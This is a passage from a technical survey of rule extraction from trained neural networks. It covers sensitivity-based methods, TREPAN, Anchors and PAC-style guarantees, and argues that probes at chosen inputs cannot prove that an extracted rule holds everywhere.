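The mistake happens when the program combines the ranges. At (0.5, 0.5), the sum x1 + x2 is 0.2 below the boundary. Each range lets its input rise by this whole margin, assuming the other input stays at 0.5. When both inputs rise by 0.2, the sum exceeds the boundary by 0.2. If a network added ten inputs in this way, the sum at the far corner of the box would exceed the boundary by nine times the margin.

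As a result, examples deep inside a class give the worst rules, although they look like the safest places to start. From (0.3, 0.3), each input can rise to 0.9 on its own, so the box extends to (0.9, 0.9). From (0.1, 0.1), each can rise to 1, so the box covers the whole square and the rule classifies every point as safe. An example on the boundary, such as (0.6, 0.6), has no margin to count twice and gives the correct box, from 0 to 0.6. The program could also get this box from (0.5, 0.5) by sharing the margin equally between the inputs, but only if the boundary were specified as a straight line with equal weights. The method doesn't need this information if the safe region is itself a box, because the range for each input then doesn't depend on the others.

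Step 4 can correct some of these errors. Suppose the training data include the unsafe example (0.65, 0.65), where the output is 0.1. With either input fixed at 0.65, the network gives "unsafe" whenever the other is above 0.55. The program therefore removes the part of the box where both inputs are above 0.55. Two box rules can describe the remaining L-shaped region, one with x1 at most 0.55 and x2 at most 0.7, and the other with these limits swapped. This reduces the unsafe area by seven-eighths, but it also excludes a few safe inputs, such as (0.56, 0.56), and leaves some violations, such as (0.54, 0.69).

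This repair depends on having a known unsafe example near the right corner. Without one, the program removes nothing. Growing more boxes from other safe examples doesn't help either, because joining rules with "or" can only add to the inputs they cover. Step 2 can also go wrong if the network switches class and back again between two values that the program tries. Thrun later also grew boxes from training examples, but kept an enlargement only after proving that it introduced no violations.

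Etchells and Lisboa's orthogonal search, published in 2006, builds boxes in much the same way. Starting from each data point, it varies one input at a time through a fixed list of values and notes where the network's classification changes. The ranges between those changes become a box rule. On the example network, a search from (0.5, 0.5) in steps of 0.1 would produce the 0.7 box again. Etchells and Lisboa reported exact rules for the Monk's problems, three artificial tasks in which known logical rules determine the classes. Those tasks have only 432 possible inputs, few enough to check every one, so the result is little evidence of how well boxes work in a continuous space.

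### Reading thresholds from peaks

Goh and Wong, whose work Corbett-Clark also reviews, used sensitivities to find the places where an input matters most. Their point sensitivity index for input i at a value t is

psi_i(t) = Σ |N(x with xi = t) − N(x with xi = t + δ)|,

where the sum runs over all the data points x and δ is a small step. In other words, set xi to t in every data point, raise it by δ, and add up the sizes of the changes in output. Repeating this for many values of t gives a graph for each input. Goh and Wong read the peaks in these graphs as thresholds and used them, fairly loosely, to write rules for some artificial data sets. The index places the threshold, and the analyst writes the rule.

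This works best when the boundary lies at a fixed value of one input. Suppose a classifier outputs "unsafe" whenever x1 is above 0.7, and an analyst applies the index to its class labels, with 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. With 100 data points and a step of 0.01, the index for x1 is 100 when the step crosses 0.7 and 0 everywhere else, so the analyst can read off the threshold. In the example network, the location of the boundary along x1 depends on x2. If x2 is spread evenly over its range, each step in x1 from 0.2 to 1 changes the label of about one point in 100. The index adds up these changes over all values of x2, so its graph is a low plateau with no peak, even though the boundary is sharp.

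A rule based on a clear peak can still be incomplete. A network might switch class at x1 = 0.3 when x2 is low and at x1 = 0.7 when x2 is high. The graph for x1 would then have two peaks, but it would not show that which one applies depends on x2. A rule-writer would have to go back to the individual data points, as with Baxt's histograms.

Engelbrecht looked for boundaries using exact derivatives instead of the finite step δ. A sigmoid output is steepest at 0.5, where a classifier normally changes class, so a data point with a large derivative is likely to be close to the decision boundary. The method calculates the derivative of the output with respect to xi at every data point and plots it against the point's value of xi. Unlike the index, the plot shows each data point separately. A narrow peak indicates a boundary at a fixed value of xi, while a wide band of similar, high values indicates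 a boundary whose position also depends on other inputs.

In one of Engelbrecht's tests, a network with four hidden units took two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. Points belonged to class 1 if x1 was at least 0.7, or if x1 was at most 0.3 and x2 was greater than −0.2 − x1. After the network was trained on 400 points, the plot for x1 had peaks near 0.3 and 0.7 and a band from about −0.8 to 0.3, all close to the true boundaries. Engelbrecht also plotted the derivatives of the hidden units. Three of the units each produced one of the boundaries, while the fourth hardly responded to either input, so the network could do without it.

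Another test shows the risk of treating every peak as a threshold. The network had to separate the inside of a circle of radius 0.5 from the outside. After 500 passes through the training data, the plot for x1 had peaks at about −0.45 and 0.48, and Engelbrecht gives −0.5 and 0.5 as the theoretical boundaries. The peaks appear near the circle's leftmost and rightmost points because the circle runs at right angles to the x1 axis there, so a small change in x1 has its greatest effect. A rule that requires both inputs to be between −0.5 and 0.5 replaces the circle with the square around it, and about 21% of that square is outside the circle.

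An analyst can infer even less from a band. A smooth version of the example network, σ(50·(x1 + x2 − 1.2)), produces a band from about 0.2 to 1 in the plots for both inputs. If the plots show only the size of the derivatives, a boundary running from (0.2, 0.2) to (1, 1) would produce the same two bands. The analyst can conclude that no single threshold will work, but still doesn't know what the rule should be.

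Derivatives at data points can also miss a boundary altogether, because the derivative's peak narrows as the output gets steeper. For the unit σ(100(x − 0.5)), the derivative is above half its maximum only when x is within about 0.018 of the boundary, and a small data set may have no points there. Hwang and colleagues had earlier tried to reach the boundary directly, by choosing an output value and adjusting the inputs by gradient descent until the network produced it. According to Engelbrecht, this approach can also miss some boundaries if it samples too few output values.

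The most practical evidence for derivative-based thresholds comes from the iris data, a standard set of four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Engelbrecht found boundaries for the species versicolor along petal length and petal width, but none along the other two measurements. Using these boundaries as thresholds in a separate rule extraction program raised the accuracy of the rules on test data by 2%, and that of the least accurate rule by 4%. The overall gain is small, and if the 2% refers to the 50 flowers in the network's test set, it amounts to one flower. Engelbrecht also stopped training when the network classified the whole test set correctly, so the test set had already influenced the network.

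### Leaving inputs and conditions out

An input with no peaks may be irrelevant. Engelbrecht checked this with 600 points from four classes that differed along only one of two inputs. The plots showed three boundaries along that input and none along the other. Viktor, Engelbrecht and Cloete had already applied this idea to rules in *Reduction of symbolic rules from artificial neural networks using sensitivity analysis* (1995). They used sensitivity analysis to find and eliminate irrelevant inputs, which removed redundant conditions from the extracted rules and gave fewer, shorter rules. It also made the search for rules much smaller, since going from ten two-valued inputs to six reduces the possible combinations of conditions from 59,049 to 729. Viktor and colleagues report that the shorter rule sets still described their test problems accurately and compared favourably with those of traditional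 rule-learning programs.

Dropping a condition from a rule can create violations but never remove them, because the shorter rule covers every input the original did and usually more. The rule "if x1 is at most 0.2 and x2 is at most 0.9, then safe" is true of the example network. Its condition on x2 is redundant, because the network is safe whenever x1 is at most 0.2. Dropping the condition on x1 instead gives "if x2 is at most 0.9, then safe", which fails at (0.9, 0.9). Yet x1 and x2 have the same sensitivity over the whole square, so no overall ranking of the inputs by sensitivity could identify the redundant condition.

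One solution is to measure sensitivities separately in each part of the input space. ANN-DT, a program that Schmitz and colleagues published in 1999, does something like this while growing a decision tree from a trained network. It uses the network to classify extra points interpolated between the training examples. In one version, the program chooses the next input to test according to how strongly the output varies with each input among the points in the current branch. Sensitivity analysis therefore determines which inputs appear in a rule and in what order, while a separate criterion sets the thresholds. In the example network, the output is constant when x1 is at most 0.2, so that branch can end without testing x2.

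Selecting inputs becomes essential when there are thousands of them. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, studied a network that sorted newsgroup posts into medicine, space, cryptography and electronics. The network had 30,346 inputs, each measuring how prominent one word was in a post, and two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units.

Their procedure uses gradients both to score words and to choose which words to keep. For each post, they calculated the derivative of the predicted topic's output with respect to every word, multiplied it by the word's input value, and kept only the sign. A word scores 1 if it is present and supports the predicted topic, −1 if it is present and counts against the topic, and 0 if it is absent. To choose the words, they calculated each word's root mean square derivative for each of the four outputs, took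 the largest of the four as the word's importance, and kept the 1,000 most important words. They then used RIPPER, a standard rule-learning program, to learn rules that predict the network's answers from the scores.

Sushil and colleagues measured fidelity by precision and recall, averaged over the four topics. Of the posts the rules assigned to a topic, the network assigned 96% to the same topic (precision), and the rules found 68% of the posts the network assigned to a topic (recall). The F-score, which combines the two, was 0.79. Choosing the words by a statistical measure of their association with the correct topics, instead of by the derivatives, gave an F-score of 0.80. The derivatives therefore did about as well as a method that needs the correct topics, which makes them useful when those topics are unavailable.

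These scores are a best case, and a typical run would score lower. RIPPER's results depended heavily on its random seed and on how many posts a rule had to cover, with standard deviations of about 10% to 18% depending on the topic. Sushil and colleagues ran it many times and kept the rules that matched the network best, because they reasonably wanted to be sure that a strange rule reflected the network and not RIPPER's settings.

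A more serious problem is that some conditions depend on the network itself. Whether a word scores 1 or −1 depends on a derivative of the network's output for the topic it predicted, so nobody can check such a condition by reading the post. The score can also reveal the predicted topic. "Medication" is likely to score 1 in a post that the network assigns to medicine and −1 in one that it assigns to electronics. Sushil and colleagues acknowledge that their features already contain some information about the network. Conditions that require a word to be absent avoid this problem, and some rules consist mostly of these. One electronics rule requires a score of 1 for "used" and the absence of eight other words, including "key" and "medication". Because it identifies electronics largely by ruling out cryptography and medicine, a reader learns something about the network from it but little about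 electronics.

### Recent work on tabular data

Networks that take tabular data suit rule extraction because columns such as age or income already mean something to a reader. Some recent work on these networks uses sensitivities to select inputs but not to produce rules. A rule learner could, for example, start from the four inputs that Miao and Matveev kept for their diabetes network, just as RIPPER started from the words that Sushil and colleagues selected.

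Other recent systems write rules without measuring sensitivity to the inputs. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's hidden activations as a set of features, only some of which are active at a time. It attaches a rule to each feature, with an average of 2.4 conditions per rule. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so each feature's weight gives its exact effect on the score for a class. This weight is a kind of sensitivity, but to a feature rather than to a column in the table, and it isn't used to write the feature's rule. Each rule is short, but on one data set an average of 19 of the 57 features were active, so explaining a single prediction would mean reading about 19 rules.

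*Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026) uses a method closer to Saito and Nakano's search. A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables, which can predict a column of a new table once it has some complete rows as examples. The paper's program, TabProbe, goes through every combination of columns up to a chosen size and builds probes that represent particular values in those columns. For each probe, it hides one column at a time and records the probability that the model gives to each possible value of that column. It writes a rule from one set of values to another value if the model gives a high enough probability to every value in the rule's condition and to the value in its conclusion.

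The first requirement helps with the unrealistic inputs that changing one value at a time can create. For instance, TabProbe can discard the combination of a child and a pension, because the model should give it a low probability. The search still takes a lot of computation. A table with 20 columns has 210 combinations of one or two columns, and for each combination the published algorithm sets up the model again for every column in the table, or 4,200 times in total.

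TabProbe records the model's predictions but does not check how they change when the same columns take other values. Suppose 95% of the patients in a table are non-smokers. The model may give "non-smoker" a high probability whatever the probe contains, and the rule "if the patient is left-handed, then the patient is a non-smoker" could pass both thresholds. The rule would be right about most left-handed patients, but only because most patients are non-smokers. A simple sensitivity test would catch this, because changing "left-handed" to "right-handed" would leave the prediction almost unchanged.

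## What "approximately correct" means for an extracted rule

The rule "if x1 and x2 are both from 0 to 0.7, then safe" covers a box with an area of 0.49, and violations take up 0.02 of that area in one corner. If inputs are spread evenly over the box, the rule is right about 95.9% of the time, which many people would call approximately correct. But this figure doesn't measure how many inputs the rule applies to, whether the network is right about them, or how serious the mistakes are. It would also change if the inputs were spread differently.

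### Four ways to judge a rule

Fidelity is agreement with the network, while accuracy is agreement with the correct answers. Coverage, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues call completeness, is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. A rule either has violations or has none. Its violation rate is the share of covered inputs that are violations, which is 4.1% for the 0.7 box. Many authors call 1 minus this rate the rule's precision.

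To calculate fidelity over the whole square, an analyst also needs a prediction for inputs outside the box. If the analyst predicts that they are all unsafe, boxes of different sizes compare as follows.

| Both inputs from 0 to | Coverage | Violation rate | Fidelity over the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36% | 0% | 68% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 4.1% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 22.2% | 77% |

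Only the 0.6 box gives a true rule, and it has the lowest fidelity. At first, enlarging the box adds more safe inputs than unsafe ones, so fidelity rises until the side reaches 0.8. At that size, the rule is wrong for one in eight of the inputs it covers. A program that searched these boxes for the highest fidelity would reject the true rule.

People often tolerate violations so that rules can cover more cases. In a two-dimensional example from Corbett-Clark's thesis, four box rules that stayed on the correct side of the boundary covered about 64% of the cases, and letting them cross it raised coverage to about 85%. To limit the damage, Corbett-Clark also measured how bad a rule's worst mistake is. For each input the rule covers, this measure divides the network's probability for the rule's class by its probability for the most likely class. The smallest of these ratios is the rule's "comparative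 safety".

The smooth version of the example network, σ(50·(x1 + x2 − 1.2)), gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.99995 when both inputs are 0.7. The 0.7 box rule therefore has a comparative safety of about 0.00005, although it is right 95.9% of the time. If a network instead gave two classes probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at every input, a rule that always chose the less likely class would never agree with the network but would still have a comparative safety of 0.82. Corbett-Clark considered random samples useless for estimating comparative safety because they would never hit the worst point in a space with many dimensions.

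### Agreeing with the network or with the world

Suppose the example network is too cautious, and real danger begins only when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.4. The 0.7 box rule is then always right about the world, even though it misdescribes the network in one corner. Changing the rule to match the network there would make it wrong about the world.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that this conflict is general. Write fN(x) for the network's class, fR(x) for the class given by the rules and h(x) for the correct class. Then

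fidelity = 1 − Prob(fR(x) ≠ fN(x)),

accuracy = 1 − Prob(fR(x) ≠ h(x)).

Where a network gives a wrong answer, an extracted rule cannot both match the network (fidelity) and be correct (accuracy). Zhou had met this problem in an earlier algorithm developed with two colleagues. One configuration had high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and another had the reverse. The standard criteria, from the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues, were fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency between training runs, and they gave no reason to prefer either configuration.

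Zhou's solution was to separate two goals. Someone who wants an accurate and readable classifier is extracting rules *using* a network and should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network is extracting rules *for* it and should ignore accuracy. Several researchers had reported rules that were more accurate than the network they came from. Zhou regarded this as a defect when the goal is to understand the network, since such rules cannot describe how the network works.

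The accuracy of the extracted rules can differ from the network's by no more than the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If the network is 90% accurate, rules with 96% fidelity to it must be between 86% and 94% accurate on the same inputs.

High fidelity is also weaker evidence about how a network works than Zhou's second goal seems to require. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that rules can match a model's predictions without reaching them in the same way. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the available data. The rule "safe if x1 is at most 0.6, otherwise unsafe" then agrees with the example network on all of that data, even though the network weights x1 and x2 equally and the rule uses only x1.

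### Fidelity depends on the distribution

If x1 and x2 vary independently and evenly over the square, the fidelity of that one-input rule falls from 100% to 76%, even though the rule and the network stay the same.

The accuracy of the 0.7 box rule varies even more. If both inputs always stay below 0.6, the rule is never wrong. If they are spread evenly over the box, it is right 95.9% of the time. If both are always between 0.6 and 0.7, their sum always exceeds 1.2 and the rule is always wrong. For a plant that normally runs at low settings but moves into that corner during an emergency, the rule would have excellent fidelity figures in normal operation and then fail in the emergency.

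Researchers usually measure fidelity on a test set, so the figure applies to inputs like those in the set. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) extracted rules from language models that judge whether text is harmful. The rules for one model matched its verdicts in 71% to 98% of cases, depending on which of five data sets was used.

### What random probes can establish

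Once the distribution is settled, random probes can limit the violation rate. Let p be the true violation rate, and draw n probes independently from the inputs that the rule covers. Each probe misses the violations with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n miss them is

(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

The right-hand side equals δ when p = ln(1/δ)/n. If the true rate were any higher, the probability of seeing no violations in n probes would be below δ. So if n probes find no violations, we can say with confidence 1 − δ that the violation rate is at most ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Fifty probes without a violation give a limit of 6%, 300 give 1%, and three million give one in a million.

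For the 0.7 box, the probability that fifty probes all miss the violations is (1 − 0.0408)^50, or about 12%. An analyst who saw no violations in those fifty probes could correctly conclude that the violation rate is probably below 6%, but would be wrong to conclude that the rule is true. More probes would lower the 6% limit, but never to 0.

The argument also requires the analyst to draw the probes at random. An analyst who starts from (0.5, 0.5) and changes one input at a time could run a million probes inside the box without finding a violation. Those probes would not test the corner, so putting n = 1,000,000 into the formula would give a meaningless limit.

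The analyst must also fix the rule before drawing the probes. Suppose a program tests 1,000 false rules, each with a violation rate of 4.1%, on fifty probes each. About 120 will pass by luck. The standard remedy comes from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately correct" means the error is at most ε, and "probably" means this holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

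If there are H candidate rules, the probability that any candidate with an error above ε survives n probes is at most H·e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = (ln H + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The 95% limit grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so allowing for all 3.5 billion candidates about 20 symptoms, as in Saito and Nakano's search, raises it only from 3/n to about 25/n.

If the analyst tests all the candidate rules on a single random sample, the limit applies to violations as a share of all inputs. A rule that covers 1% of the inputs and is wrong about every one of them then has an error of only 1%. To limit the share of covered inputs that it gets wrong, the analyst needs enough probes that meet the rule's condition.

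### The error from ignoring an input

Sensitivity indices can also bound the error of an approximation. A rule that leaves out an input treats it as if it did not matter, so it helps to know how much the network's output would change if that input were fixed at some value c. Sobol', Tarantola and colleagues (2007) answered this for independent inputs in *Estimating the approximation error when fixing unessential factors in global sensitivity analysis*. Let E(c) be the average squared difference between the original output and the output with the input fixed at c, divided by the variance of the original output. Let T be the input's total sensitivity index. They proved that E(c) is never less than T, and that its average over randomly chosen values of c is 2T.

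It follows that E(c)/T − 1 is never negative and has an average of 1. Such a quantity can reach 1/ε with probability at most ε, since otherwise its average would exceed 1. So with probability greater than 1 − ε,

E(c) < (1 + 1/ε)·T.

At least half of all choices of c therefore give an error below 3T, and at least 95% give an error below 21T. In one test, an input with a total index of 0.01 produced an average error of 2% of the variance, as the theorem requires. The error for individual values of c ranged from about 1% to 4%.

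For class labels, this result translates directly into fidelity. If safe input points are labelled 0 and unsafe ones 1, the squared difference between two labels is 1 when the classes differ and 0 when they agree, so E(c)·D is exactly the share of points whose class changes when a variable is frozen. In the example network, D for the labels is 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.218, and each variable's total index is about 0.69. Freezing either variable at a random value therefore changes the class of 2 × 0.69 × 0.218, or about 30%, of the points on average, so neither can be ignored. With the same D, freezing a variable whose total index is 0.01 would change the class of only 0.4% of the points on average, and of less than 4.6% for at least 95% of the frozen values.

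The theorem limits the average error over the whole input space, not the error at any particular input. In the function x1 + 100·ReLU(x2 − 0.99), freezing x2 at 0.5 gives an average squared error of just under 4% of the variance, but at x2 = 1 the output is off by 1. *Assessing the predictive impact of factor fixing* (2022) found that freezing inputs in a 21-input test function sometimes caused large errors that the preliminary sensitivity analysis had not suggested, and that the number of inputs that could be frozen depended on the values they were frozen at.

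### TREPAN

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik built statistical tests into their tree-growing program, TREPAN. An ordinary decision-tree program has fewer and fewer training examples as it moves down the tree, so its lower branches are often based on little evidence. TREPAN makes up the shortage by generating extra inputs and querying the network about them, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing the test at each node. To generate these inputs, it models how each feature is distributed in the training data, then draws random feature values that satisfy the conditions on the current branch.

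The program expands the branch where the tree's agreement with the network could improve most. It estimates the possible improvement by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. It stops expanding a branch when it is very likely that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik allowed 5% impurity and a 5% risk of error, so the 0.7 box, with 4.1% violations, is pure enough to become a finished rule.

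They tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer, using data on heart disease, congressional votes and two kinds of DNA sequence.

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

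The trees were small, averaging about 9 to 12 tests each, and more accurate than trees that two standard programs learned directly from the data. They did well as readable classifiers but were rougher as descriptions of the networks, since their predictions differed from the networks' on 4% to 14% of the test examples.

The promoter data also show how Zhou's conflict arises. There are only two classes, so whenever the tree and the network disagreed, exactly one of them was right. They disagreed on 14.3% of the examples, and the network was more accurate by 3 percentage points, so only the network was right on about 8.7% of all examples and only the tree on about 5.7%. The network misclassified 9.4% of the examples, which means the tree corrected more than half of the network's mistakes, and each correction lowered the tree's fidelity.

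TREPAN samples each feature separately, so its generated inputs can combine values that never occur together in real data. The 5% standard applies to those generated inputs, while the fidelity figures come from real test examples. A tree can therefore meet the standard on every branch and still have a fidelity below 95%. The tree may also reach its size limit before every branch meets the standard.

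### Anchors and the check on its precision

The later paper *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses a rule, called an anchor, to explain a single prediction instead of the whole model. The rule's precision is the probability that the model gives the same prediction for a random input that meets the rule's condition, and its coverage is the probability that a random input meets that condition. An anchor must apply to the input being explained and have a precision of at least τ, usually 95%, with probability at least 1 − δ.

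The program starts with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. It compares candidates by drawing random inputs that meet each one's conditions and counting how often the model's prediction stays the same. It draws more samples for candidates that are hard to tell apart, and keeps the ten best at each stage. A candidate qualifies once the lower confidence limit on its precision is above τ. Of the qualifying rules it finds, the program returns the one with the greatest coverage. If inputs are evenly spread, the 0.7 box would qualify as an anchor for (0.5, 0.5), and the program would rank it above the true 0.6 box because it covers more.

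Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on three tabular data sets about income, re-arrest after prison and loans. For neural networks with two hidden layers, the anchors had an average precision of 95.6%, 93.4% and 96.7% on separate test data, but their average coverage was only 7.6%, 1.1% and 16.6%. Near a decision boundary, an anchor may need so many conditions that it applies to almost nothing else; one income prediction needed nine conditions.

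One benefit of the low coverage is that readers can tell when a rule does not apply. In a study, 26 people who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course tried to predict a model's outputs, with the option of answering "I don't know". After seeing one anchor, they made predictions for 25% to 43% of the cases, depending on the task, and 93% to 100% of those predictions were right. But readers can still infer too much from a rule's wording. *CFIRE* (2025) gives an example in which the anchors' conditions limit values on one side only, so readers could infer that the model's behaviour never changes however far a value goes in the other direction.

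In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (2019), Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues checked the precision that Anchors reports. They used binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly. They added the anchor's conditions to this formula. A counting program then estimated how many combinations of input values met the conditions, and how many of those led the network to give the anchor's prediction. Dividing the second count by the first gives the precision.

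Narodytska and colleagues examined anchors for 300 predictions from each of the same three kinds of data. The anchors' reported precision averaged about 0.99. The precision calculated by counting differed from the reported figure by an average of 0.34 for income, 0.25 for re-arrest and 0.13 for loans. They concluded that some reported figures were unrealistically high. The counting program guarantees only a rough answer, but its error in practice is usually around 4%, too small to explain these gaps.

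The distribution is a better explanation. The count gives every combination of values equal weight, including a husband who has never married. Anchors fixes the values in the rule and takes the rest from real records, so its samples rarely include such combinations. The gaps also shrank, to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08, when Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that shared at least half of their remaining values with the original one. Both precision figures can be right, each for its own distribution. The check is strong evidence that "99% precise" means little to a reader who doesn't know which inputs the program sampled, but it does not prove that the sampling in Anchors was faulty.

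### Newer statistical guarantees

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues applied PAC learning to whole decision trees. Their program, TREPAC, calculates how many examples it needs for a chosen level of fidelity, including when the tree makes up to k mistakes on those examples. They used it on four language models that fill in missing words. Each sentence gave a person's birth period, location and occupation but left the pronoun blank, and the tree had to predict whether the model would choose "he" or "she". The most common rule in the trees predicted "she" for nurses.

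The guarantee was a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence, which required between 124 and 546 examples, depending on the size of the tree and the number of mistakes allowed. The lowest figure, 124, is for trees with three tests and no mistakes. The standard PAC formula gives 133 for that case, and the published figure is lower because one step in its proof fails when k is 0. The guarantee still holds here, because with the 3^22 candidate trees that Ozaki and colleagues assumed, 124 examples leave a risk of about 3^22 × 0.8^124, or 3%, which is within the permitted 10%.

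A bigger objection is that their template can produce only 360 different sentences. Running a model on all of them would have given the exact fidelity of any tree, with no need for a confidence level. Some of the samples were larger than this full set. The experiment works as a demonstration, but a sampling guarantee is useful only when there are too many inputs to try.

Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming*, proved a guarantee for rules that explain single predictions, as anchors do. Their program draws labelled samples from the model and searches for the rule with the fewest errors on them, using at most k conditions. With d yes-or-no features, the number of samples it needs is

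(2/ε²)·(k·ln d + ln(2/δ)).

For 60 features, five conditions, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 4,800 samples. The formula has ε² where the earlier one has ε because there may be no short rule that fits the model perfectly. In that case, the program has to estimate error rates, which takes more samples than ruling out candidates that make any mistake.

The guarantee applies to the rules' average error over random inputs to be explained, and Koriche and colleagues warn that it does not hold for every input. A rule's overall error can be small while its violation rate is large. For example, a rule that covers 1% of the inputs can be wrong on all of them and add only 1% to the total error.

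Koriche and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on small neural networks trained on 25 data sets. With at most five conditions per rule, their average violation rate was below 20% on 20 of the data sets, while the rate for Anchors ranged from 28% to 97%. Part of the difference arose because Anchors sometimes returned a rule for a class other than the one the model predicted. The test inputs may explain more of the difference. The researchers divided each numerical measurement into three ranges and then set every yes-or-no feature at random. If each range has its own feature, a flower in the iris data can have petals that are short, medium and long at once, and only about 2% of the random inputs describe a possible flower. The comparison is fair for evenly spread inputs, but it is poor evidence of how either method would perform on real ones.

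Other recent work reports high fidelity without guaranteeing it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from simplified graph networks, which classify items using the links between them. On PubMed, a network of linked medical papers, its 31 rules matched the model on 99.9% of the test items, compared with 69.7% for the 153 rules of an earlier method. The paper's explanations of individual items come with guarantees, but there is no guarantee that the model will give a global rule's answer whenever the rule's conditions are met.

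## Why tests and derivatives at chosen inputs do not prove a rule

A rule makes a claim about every input that meets its condition, but an analyst can only probe a network at the inputs he or she chooses. The argument that such probes cannot prove a rule has four premises:

1. Probes and derivatives describe the network at finitely many points.
2. Without a limit on how fast the output can change, those points do not fix the output anywhere else.
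3. Inputs interact, so ranges found by changing one input at a time do not combine into a safe box.
4. A rule can be right almost everywhere on average and still be badly wrong in the worst case.

The conclusion follows from the first two premises alone. The third explains how a thorough one-at-a-time search can still produce a false rule, and the fourth explains why that rule may still score highly. All four face objections. The most serious is that real networks may be smooth enough for tests at chosen inputs to determine how they behave between those inputs. This objection is partly right.

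### Finitely many points

Mathematically, a box such as "x1 and x2 from 0 to 0.6" contains infinitely many inputs, and nobody can run a network on all of them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of inputs they can represent is finite, and some networks can be tested on every possible input, as with the 432 in the Monk's problems. But the usual 32-bit number format has about a billion values between 0 and 1, so two inputs have about 10^18 combinations. A computer that ran the network a billion times a second would need more than 30 years to try them all.

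Derivatives do not remove this limit, although they describe how the output changes around a point. In a ReLU network, the derivatives at a point hold throughout the linear piece that contains it, but they do not show how large that piece is. In the example network, both derivatives are 0 at (0.5, 0.5) and also at (0.5, 0.699), which is less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

Van der Zwaag, Slump and Spaanenburg wrote in *Analysis of Neural Networks in Terms of Domain Functions* (2002) that most networks either are so nonlinear that a sensitivity analysis would be valid for only a small part of the input space, or have so many inputs that an extracted rule base would be too large to read. They added that users of a safety-critical system need to know how it behaves in extreme circumstances, examples of which are rare by nature. An analyst is therefore least likely to have data on the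 extreme inputs, which matter most.

### What can happen between the points

A few extra units can change a network's output between the probes without changing anything at them. Consider this function of one input:

s(x) = [ReLU(x − a + w) − 2·ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w)]/w.

The function s(x) is 0 everywhere except within a distance w of a, where it rises to a peak of 1 at a. For two inputs, ReLU(s(x1) + s(x2) − 1) is a spike that reaches 1 at (a, a) and is 0 wherever s(x1) or s(x2) is 0.

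Suppose an analyst probes the example network at all 10,201 points of a grid with a spacing of 0.01. A spike with a = 0.305 and w = 0.004 fits between the grid lines. Adding it to the network takes seven units and makes (0.305, 0.305) unsafe, with an output of 1. The rule "if x1 and x2 are both from 0 to 0.6, then safe" was true and is now false, but every output and derivative on the grid is unchanged. On a finer grid, a narrower spike would have the same effect. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, two networks can differ in ways that no efficient method can detect by probing alone.

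A similar argument proves Premise 2 in general. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left open. They proved that if the analyst knows only that a function is differentiable, its derivative at a point is uninformative, because altering the function in a tiny region around that point can give it any slope there. Derivatives at any finite number of points are uninformative for the same reason.

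If a function's slope is limited, its output at one input restricts what its outputs can be at nearby inputs. The derivative at that input adds nothing to this, because the slope could be different immediately beside it. Derivatives become informative only if the slope also changes slowly. It does in a sigmoid network with moderate weights, but in a ReLU network it can jump at the edge of any linear piece.

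Günther and colleagues proved a similar result about box rules. An anchor is informative about decision trees of unlimited depth if and only if its precision is exactly 100%. Their standard counts only conclusions that are certain. If an anchor is 95% precise, a random input from its box will probably get the stated class, which is useful to know, but they leave such high-probability conclusions to future work. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the sampling bound of 3/n, but it rules out treating that bound as a proof.

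### Adversarial examples

The spike in the example network was added by hand, and a network trained on real data might not contain one. The best evidence that trained networks do change sharply between tested inputs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace their discovery to two groups, led by Biggio and by Szegedy. Many trained image classifiers change their answer after an alteration too small to see. Brau and colleagues note that such alterations take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance.

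Simple arithmetic helps explain why both can be true. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a unit adds them all with weights of 1 or −1, and each value changes by 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 1.7. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by 96. An attacker who follows the derivative can find the second kind of change almost at once, while random testing would practically never find it.

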